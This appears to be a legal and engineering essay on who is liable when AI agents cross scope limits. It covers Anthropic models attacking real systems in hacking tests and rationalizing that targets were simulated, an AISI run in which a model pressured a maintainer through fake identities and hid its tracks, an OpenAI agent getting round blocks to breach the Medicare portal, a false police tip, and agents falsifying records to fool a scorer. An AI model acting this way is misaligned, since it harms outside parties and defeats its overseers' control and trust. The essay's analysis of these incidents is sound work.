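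The model's behaviour depended on its belief, as the doctrine would require. Researchers replayed the moment when it had recognized a real company. It stopped in every run if they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, but never if they disguised the company as a fictitious one. When the model was given a way to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

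But in unedited replays from the same moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had pointed to the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but that decision may have been luck. When asked whether it would continue if it knew the target was real, the model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The interpretability tools detected signs of rationalization in only 10 of the 210. They also detected a consistent sign of rationalization at one point in the original run, where the model had established that its internet access was real and went on building reasons to continue. A defence of mistake would be weakest from that point on.

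Replays provide evidence that no human trial has, because nobody can put a defendant through the same events again. But they measure a tendency, and a court wants to know what the defendant believed on one occasion. American courts generally exclude evidence of a person's character when it is offered to show that he acted in line with it, because juries may convict him for being the wrong sort of person. That concern hardly applies to software, and testing a model again seems more like testing a car's brakes after a crash. Even so, the fact that a model concludes the internet is fake in 75% of replays does not establish what happened in the original run.

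The source of the mistake also matters. If an employer assures a human tester that he is offline and everything he sees is simulated, the tester has a good defence, and the question becomes whether the employer is liable. Anthropic gave its models that assurance but wrongly believed it was true, so it did not knowingly send them into anyone's systems. A claim against Anthropic would more likely be for negligence. Such a claimant could use Anthropic's own list of precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran.

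### Opus 4.7 and belief in permission

Opus 4.7 knew, in the sense used here, that its target was real. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and when questioned, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real. But 75% of the time it also said it was authorized to enter. Its main explanation was that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part.

This resembles an honest but unreasonable belief in permission. The belief was unreasonable because the model relied on little more than a similar name and its ability to reach the site. It had slightly better evidence in the company's system, where it found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com". These could easily have looked like proof that the site belonged to the exercise, but Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them behind when they intruded.

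A human defendant's honest belief can defeat a charge that requires knowledge, even if the belief is unreasonable. Someone who honestly but unreasonably believes he is authorized is therefore probably not guilty under the UK's Computer Misuse Act. He is probably not guilty under the CFAA either, since he does not intend any unauthorized access. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a pilot had stopped filing tax returns, partly because he thought wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that an honest belief could defeat the charges even if it was unreasonable, but added that the more unreasonable the belief, the more likely a jury is to doubt that the defendant held it. Tax crimes have special rules about mistakes of law, but in other cases too, the unreasonableness of a belief is evidence that the defendant did not hold it.

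Resampling supports the view that permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior. In unmodified replays, the model interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already accepted that the company was real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions were limited to reading. A direct message from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

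The belief looks weaker because the model conceded that it had no permission every time researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system. A human who conceded so quickly would seem either to have been bluffing or never to have thought about permission. The second explanation is more plausible here, because the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. Such ignorance would still help a human defendant against a charge requiring knowledge, since it rules out knowledge just as a mistaken belief does. It would not help against a negligence claim, where the fault is failing to ask an obvious question.

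The early Opus 4.6 model was similar. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it wrote as though its targets belonged to the exercise, and it never asked whether it had permission. Anthropic examined this run less closely, but the model's case is the most sympathetic of the four because it tried eight times to quit, which a human tester could have done by going home.

These doctrines help sort the evidence, but lawyers made them to decide whether a person deserves punishment. A finding that Opus 4.7 honestly believed it had permission would excuse nobody, because no law could have punished the model. Whether that finding could help establish the developer's fault depends on the theory of attribution.

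### Repeating the incidents

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 test runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

These figures probably overstate how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true. This makes it hard to tell whether they concluded this from good evidence or because it gave them an excuse to act.

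Mythos 5's poor result may partly reflect a decision by Anthropic's staff. They had trained two versions of the model, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. The version without this practice behaved slightly worse in tests, but employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake based on imperfect information. A negligence claimant would be interested in this decision because people made it knowing the test results, though the difference was small.

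The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that the incident caused no real-world harm.

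The defence of mistake is weaker here because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told them to stay off the internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents. Covering one's tracks suggests a guilty mind in a human, but it is weaker evidence against a model that may have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, since fooling that character could be part of the exercise.

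Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the run in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Given enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run they observed with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

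They also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons they identified favoured a simulation, which is hard to explain as random error.

If a human said that an attack would hurt a real person and then carried it out, a jury would have little trouble finding knowledge. A model's answer is weaker evidence because it comes from a separate run from the attack, and the question itself may have prompted the model to recognize the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training which governs the model's answers may not carry over fully to long, difficult tasks. The problem is not limited to Mythos 5, since six of the seven models they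 compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would cause harm.

In the larger test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models were also much better at recognizing that their behaviour was being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason.

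METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate OpenAI, has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents independently. Anthropic promised METR access to its employees and to transcripts from before and after the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which they can agree to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on Anthropic's incidents or AISI's transcripts.

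### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

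Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Pennsylvania's offence of making false reports closely follows the Model Penal Code. One version covers a person who reports an incident knowing that it never happened, which does not fit because the murders were real. Another covers a person who pretends to have information about an offence when he knows he has none. Under that version, "knowingly false" would mean that the sender recognized he had no information, and a prosecutor would not have to prove what really happened to the victim.

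A language model could fail to meet that description in two ways. It might produce a plausible statement without any sign of recognizing that it had made it up, as models often do when they get facts wrong, and the tip would then be false but not knowingly false. Or it might recognize that it was inventing the details but take the website for a mock-up, and so not realize that the tip would reach real police. Something similar happened in Mythos 5's training, where the model sometimes filled in application forms with invented personal details and justified this by saying the site was simulated. A model would resemble a human liar only if it recognized both that the details were invented and that the police were real.

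Researchers could try to tell these possibilities apart with the methods they used on the other models. They could check whether anything Haiku 4.5 had read supported the tip, and whether its reasoning mentioned making up the details. They could also replay the run with a clear notice that detectives read every submission. If the model stopped sending tips, that would suggest it had misunderstood where they were going. If it kept sending them, that misunderstanding would be a poor explanation. A prosecutor would still need to find a person who knew about the tip when the model sent it.

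## The Medicare portal breach and corporate fault in Australian law

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for health statistics broke into an Australian government website. Like the timber agent, it was trying to answer a research question, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were taking part in hacking exercises. The breach also falls under a different kind of corporate criminal law, because in Australia a prosecutor can use a company's culture to prove that the company had a guilty state of mind. Such evidence might establish the intention that is so hard to prove under the CFAA.

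### Looking for the cost of skin medicines

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the experimental model, which it was training and evaluating. It did not plan to release the model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI gives such models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and interpret public information. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

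The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures on the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology based on documents tabled in parliament, dates this to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

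The agent found a way into the non-public part of the service without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in New York that the agent had met "repeated blocks" and found a way around them (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On that description, this was probably a knowing scope violation, but the evidence is weaker than for Hugging Face. The public accounts describe the agent's actions but don't quote its reasoning, and a blocked request can look like a technical fault. The agent's failed attempts to bypass access controls at the Institute are better evidence, because access controls exist to keep people out. The agent also had less reason than Anthropic's models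 to think its target was simulated, since its task was to find real figures on real websites.

It is less clear which instruction, if any, it broke. OpenAI says its models are "supposed to" answer such questions from published statistics, which could describe either a rule in the prompt or only what the staff expected.

OpenAI's review found activity at four organizations. The table combines Gibson's account with the notification dates from *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (Tilo, 2026).

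| Organization | What OpenAI's agents obtained | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey results, using an exposed access key | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and website metadata, through a public mapping tool | 18 September |
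| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

### Three months before anyone said so

OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws.

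The email offered a briefing and described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, somewhat like an outside researcher reporting a bug. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

The government was also slow. Services Australia noticed the email a day and a half after it arrived, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and alert the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on 24 September, complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the public mailbox was an unacceptable way to notify a government. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) replied that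 the company had notified the organizations and was giving them technical information.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, thought it "relatively minor" in its effects but still unacceptable.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government within days. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed its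 models' unintended actions on other governments' websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The offence of accessing restricted data

The obvious federal charge is unauthorized access to, or modification of, restricted data, under Part 10.7 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code. In outline, and setting aside any recent amendment, the prosecution must prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it and knew it was unauthorized. Data is restricted if an access control system protects it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, which converts to a fine of around A$200,000 for a company.

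The offence resembles the CFAA after *Van Buren* because it requires an access control system, so a limit stated only in words is not enough. This requirement also helps to classify the four Australian incidents. The Institute's public statistics were not restricted. The internal files at Services Australia probably were, if some control, even a flawed one, normally kept the public out. Victoria's data is harder to classify. The agents used an exposed key, much as the timber agent used a password it had found, but OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the data was meant to be public.

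The offence can apply to OpenAI even though its staff and computers were abroad, because Part 10.7 covers conduct in another country if a result of that conduct occurs in Australia. But prosecuting a foreign company for acts done entirely overseas generally needs the Attorney-General's consent.

OpenAI also admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". But it made this admission after an investigation, and the admission is about what the models did. A prosecutor would need to show that somebody intended the access and knew at the time that it was unauthorized.

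"Intention" is a little broader in the Code than in everyday speech. A person intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. If OpenAI's researchers had known that their agents would break into websites whenever public sources ran out, and had run them anyway, that might be enough. Being aware of a risk that the agents would do so would not be enough. Part 10.7 also contains a more serious offence about impairing data, for which recklessness about the impairment is enough, but as in the British Act, the person must still know that the modification is unauthorized.

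### Experts for and against a prosecution

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, thinks Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable. He calls OpenAI's security woeful and says a developer can prevent such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, worries that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent, since more hacks are likely. She also finds it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned when developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

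Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, could not say whether anyone had committed an offence but considers AI agents "a poor fit" for offences of this kind. Since an agent has no legal personality, the prosecutor has to prove the intention and knowledge of the person or company that deployed it. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator did not direct or foresee.

These views can be reconciled. Walsh and McKay argue that OpenAI was careless, and perhaps that it should have expected what happened, but the offence requires intention and knowledge, and carelessness does not prove either. Walsh's remedy is too simple for this case because the agent's task was to do research on the web. OpenAI could have let it read pages while blocking other kinds of request, or monitored it more closely. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

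McKay's point could be more damaging. If OpenAI rewards persistence in training and a model then persists past an access control, the company has at least contributed to the behaviour. Whether this could count as corporate fault depends on another part of the Code.

### Is a software agent an "agent"?

Part 2.5 of the Code sets out when a company is criminally responsible. It deals with the physical element (here, causing the access) separately from the fault elements (here, intention and knowledge). The company is responsible for a physical element if an employee, agent or officer carries it out within the scope of their job or their actual or apparent authority.

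A court would probably not accept that OpenAI accessed the portal just because the system was working for OpenAI and OpenAI calls it an agent. In law, an agent is a person, or sometimes a company, whom somebody has authorized to act for them. Computer scientists use the word differently, and Parliament is unlikely to have had their meaning in mind when it passed the Code in 1995. Hattie's remark about legal personality also supports this reading.

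Part 2.5 arguably exists to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming whoever does their work, and it would be strange if a company could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program. That is a good reason for Parliament to amend the Code, but courts are reluctant to widen criminal liability by giving an old word a new meaning. Even if a court accepted this argument, the prosecutor would have to show that the break-in was within the software's authority, and OpenAI says it was not.

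The employee who started the run is a better candidate for the physical element. That person set a model to work with live internet access and without the full set of safeguards, as part of an ordinary job. Under Part 10.7, a person causes unauthorized access if his conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI could reply that the real cause was the model's choice to get around the blocks, but a later choice usually relieves an earlier actor of responsibility only if it is the free choice of another person, and a model isn't a person. Calling the model a tool would not help OpenAI either, because no outsider was using it, here or in the Hugging Face case.

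The physical element is therefore a manageable problem for the prosecution. The employee presumably expected the model to look up published figures, so the prosecution would have to look beyond the employee for intention and knowledge.

### Fault without a guilty employee

A company has the required intention or knowledge under Part 2.5 if it authorized or permitted the offence, even tacitly. A prosecutor can prove this through what the board or a senior manager did, by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or by showing that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, which need only have existed in the part of the company where the activity took place.

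Suppose investigators found messages in which OpenAI's research staff routinely joked about agents breaking into websites, and found that the team had a practice of keeping the answers if they were correct. No message mentions Medicare, and nobody knew about this run. An American prosecutor would struggle to use those messages to prove an intent to access Services Australia's computers, for the same reasons as in the Hugging Face case. An Australian prosecutor could argue that the practice amounted to permission, without identifying anyone who intended the access.

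The Code requires the company to have permitted "the offence", so OpenAI could argue that if no human intended the access, there was no complete offence for it to permit. The more natural reading is that the employee's conduct supplies the physical element and the company's culture supplies the fault, since otherwise the culture rule would add little in the cases where it is most needed. But courts have had few chances to interpret these provisions.

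The public evidence of such a culture at OpenAI is mixed, and much of it dates from after the Medicare breach. By 18 June, staff had seen only the first signs of agents reaching the internet without permission. The decisions to let a misbehaving run continue and to resume the hacking tests came later, though a prosecutor could use them as evidence of an attitude that already existed in June. OpenAI would answer that those decisions concerned different tests and its own network, and that misjudging a containment problem is very different from tolerating crime.

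Agents sometimes earned training rewards for probing forbidden systems, and rewarding them for this might also be a relevant practice. In a human workplace, bonuses for staff who got data by any means would be good evidence of a culture that encouraged lawbreaking. The analogy is weaker if, as OpenAI's account suggests, the managers didn't yet know what they were rewarding, but it would be much stronger if the company kept rewarding the behaviour after finding out.

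Failure to maintain a culture of compliance is the easier ground to argue. OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had entered a government server, and did so only through a retrospective review. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who concluded that even one of the best-resourced labs could not see in real time that its own agent was interfering with somebody else's system. A prosecutor could argue that a company cannot be requiring compliance if it does not check what its agents are doing.

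This argument risks turning an offence that requires intention into one that requires only negligence. Almost any company whose software escapes its control could have had a more careful culture, so a court would probably want evidence that OpenAI accepted break-ins, or at least was indifferent to them. Based on what is publicly known, a prosecution would probably fail for lack of such evidence. But investigators could look for it in OpenAI's records, whereas a case under the CFAA might fail because no person had the required intent.

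### Privacy and negligence

Privacy law barely applies so far, because it protects information about people, and the agent seems to have taken program files and aggregate figures. OpenAI would have faced greater legal risk if the agent had opened patient records. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy that was intentional or reckless. A claimant would still need to attribute the recklessness to a person or company, but that should be easier than proving that someone intended the access.

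To win a negligence claim, Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty and that the breach caused a loss, most likely the cost of the forensic investigation. The main dispute would be over whether OpenAI owed a duty, because Australian courts are cautious about purely financial losses between parties with no contract. OpenAI might also point to the flaw in the portal, but that would probably be a weak defence.

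To determine the standard of care, a court could look at official guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organizations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behaviour and a way to halt an agent mid-task. The guidance dates from 24 July, five weeks after the breach, so OpenAI could not have followed it at the time. A developer whose agent did the same thing today would find it harder to justify a lack of monitoring.

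### The official response

Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review how Australia responds to AI-related cyber incidents and consider changes to the law. He also promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) confirms that the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Albanese told reporters that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but while investigations continued, Services Australia would not say whether it was seeking any.

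By 29 September he was describing OpenAI as "very constructive". The company has promised to set up its own taskforce, with independent Australian experts, to recommend policies on the risks from agents. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, said companies of this size "will respond to strength". She wants a tougher response, with a moratorium on new data centres until Australia regulates AI properly.

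As of early December 2026, the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Its national standards for AI and data centres, expected the same year, may include a duty to report accidental hacks. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support such a duty. It would address the delay in reporting, which angered ministers most, but would not settle who is responsible for the break-in.

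If Parliament wanted to make careless deployment a crime, it could create an offence based on negligence. Part 2.5 already has rules for applying such an offence to companies. A court can assess a company's conduct as a whole, adding together what different employees did, even if no single employee was negligent. Inadequate supervision and failure to pass information to the people who needed it both count as evidence of negligence, and OpenAI's handling of the early warnings fits that description fairly well. These rules don't help a prosecutor under the present hacking offence, because it requires more than negligence.

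## The Tempe crash and the fault categories of safety engineering

Under Australian law, a company's culture can help prove that the company committed a crime. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An official inquiry found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to her death, but Uber faced no charges in the United States. As far as the records show, the car's driving system was working as designed. Safety engineers' categories for such accidents help to show what is unusual about an agent that recognizes a limit and crosses it.

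### The last 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

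| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so steer around it |
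| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but hold off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Slow down gradually and sound an alert |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded its record of her past positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing that way.

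Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. In an emergency, the system waited for the hazard to pass or for the operator to step in, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed (0.71 g) could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system did not brake hard to soften the impact.

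With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, braking at that rate would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably much more slowly than the actual 39 mph.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's system switched these off while it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organization,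 also found that a standard model would avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow considerably before hitting it.

Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up a second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked the video from the operator-facing cameras.

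### The legal outcome

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. The county attorney there found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a short letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

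Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show and said she had been reading work messages on another phone. One told the judge that with a single employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when" (Newsday (2023)).

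There was reason to blame Vasquez, because she had real control over the car and could probably have prevented the death. But Uber's decisions had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous, and nobody faced charges over those decisions. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. An AI agent may have no human monitor at all. No one is known to have been watching when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

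### Malfunction, insufficiency and misuse

The car industry divides safety problems between two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning behaviour, including random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out sensor, and systematic failures, such as a programming error. Its first edition, ISO (2011), explicitly excluded "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing is broken.

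In the Tempe crash, the driving system reported no failures, and investigators found no mechanical defects that could have affected the car. The crash fits better under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, where the specification or the system's performance falls short. Uber's system had both problems, because its designers had not allowed for jaywalkers and it could not consistently classify a woman pushing a bicycle. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes looking at a phone in a car that mostly drives itself. Neither standard governed Uber's prototype, because both apply to series production vehicles and ISO 21448 came out four years after the crash, but their vocabulary fits the case well.

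The two categories call for different remedies. After a malfunction, an engineer repairs the part or adds a backup. After a functional insufficiency, repair is useless because a perfect copy of the system would do the same thing again. Uber had to change the design. It made the software keep an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, phased out the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on, having moved its own radars to a different frequency. It also put a second person back in the car. (Whether an insufficiency is a defect in law is a question for product liability.)

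The timber agent looks like another case of functional insufficiency. Its browser and model ran normally, but the model did not reliably follow a one-sentence instruction. The research firm's specification may also have been at fault if it did not cover what to do when the public sources ran out. The login can still count as a malfunction even though there is no broken part to replace.

The Tempe crash differs from the agent's case in what the machine recognized. Nothing in the car's data suggests that it identified a person and drove on. It came closest to doing so 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it had identified a bicycle in its path and still delayed braking. But Uber's engineers had chosen that delay in advance and could explain why, whereas nobody at the research firm had decided that the agent should use stray passwords.

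ISO 21448 covers little deliberate conduct. It excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. One example, from a draft of the standard quoted by GlobalSpec, is a driver who attaches a fake hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for real ones. The predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), referred to misuse "by persons", so it was evidently written with human users in mind.

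Some of OpenAI's agents experimented with falsified records to fool an automated scorer, which is rather like attaching a fake hand. Excluding feature abuse makes sense for cars because a manufacturer can't design against every determined driver. It makes much less sense when the product itself does the deceiving, because the developer trained the product. An engineer who applied the standard to agents would therefore have to drop this exclusion, at least for the agent's own conduct.

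### Accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control and does not start from broken parts. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The diagram includes managers and operators as well as software, with commands running down and feedback running up.

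The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and Tempe supplies an example of each:

- A controller does not give a command that safety requires. The driving system never ordered hard braking.
- It gives a command that creates a danger. Switching on Uber's system switched off Volvo's braking.
- It gives the command at the wrong time. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.
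- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. The system suppressed braking for a full second when it had only 1.2 seconds left.

The last step is to ask why a controller would do any of these things. A common reason is that its picture of the situation is wrong, as when Uber's software treated a moving woman as a stationary object.

STPA handles knowing scope violations better than the car standards do, because it classifies the login as an unsafe command whether or not the agent recognized the limit. It considers that recognition only in its last step. If the timber agent mistook the members' page for a public one, clearer labelling might be enough to stop it. If it wrote that the page was off limits and logged in anyway, better information would not help, and the engineer would have to change the training or block the login technically. Anthropic's experiments suggest that Opus 4.7 was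 closer to the first case and Mythos 5 to the second.

The method also puts people's decisions in the same diagram as the agent's. OpenAI's on-call staff did not stop the June test run, which an analyst would record as a missing command, and OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July while the environment was still unsafe. STPA does not establish whose lapse was worse or who should pay for it. An analyst drawing the diagram in June could also easily have left out Hugging Face, and the analysis would then not have flagged any command as unsafe for it.

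### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists have a more general vocabulary, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

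In Uber's car, the fault was the design decision to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed. The fault stayed dormant while classifications were stable, and Herzberg's crossing activated it. The resulting error was that the car's model of the road showed a stationary object where she was walking. The failure was that the car drove on as if its path were clear. An error does not always lead to a failure. If Vasquez had braked in time, Herzberg would have lived even though the car's model was just as wrong.

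A system can fail even when it meets its specification, because the specification may not describe what people needed. Avižienis and colleagues accept that such failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognize them only afterwards.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises during development or use and whether it lies in hardware or software. Two of the viewpoints bear on agents. *Objective* separates malicious faults, introduced to cause harm, from nonmalicious ones. *Intent* then divides the nonmalicious faults into mistakes, which the person is unaware of making, and bad decisions, which are intended actions that turn out to be wrong. Uber's one-second delay was a bad decision in this sense, because it was deliberate but not malicious.

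One kind of deliberate, nonmalicious fault closely resembles a knowing scope violation. An operator may be trying to overcome an unforeseen situation, or may be "deliberately violating an operating procedure without having realized the possibly damaging consequences". A human assistant who used the forum password to finish his report would fit this description well.

The timber agent does not qualify, because the taxonomy applies objective and intent only to human-made faults. Natural faults, such as damage from cosmic rays, have neither. Avižienis and colleagues define intruders as malicious entities that try to exceed their authority, and they do include "humans and other systems" among them, with malicious software as an example. But a virus is malicious only because its author was. In the timber case, the developer, the firm and the analyst all wanted a lawful report, so the software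 is not malicious in this sense.

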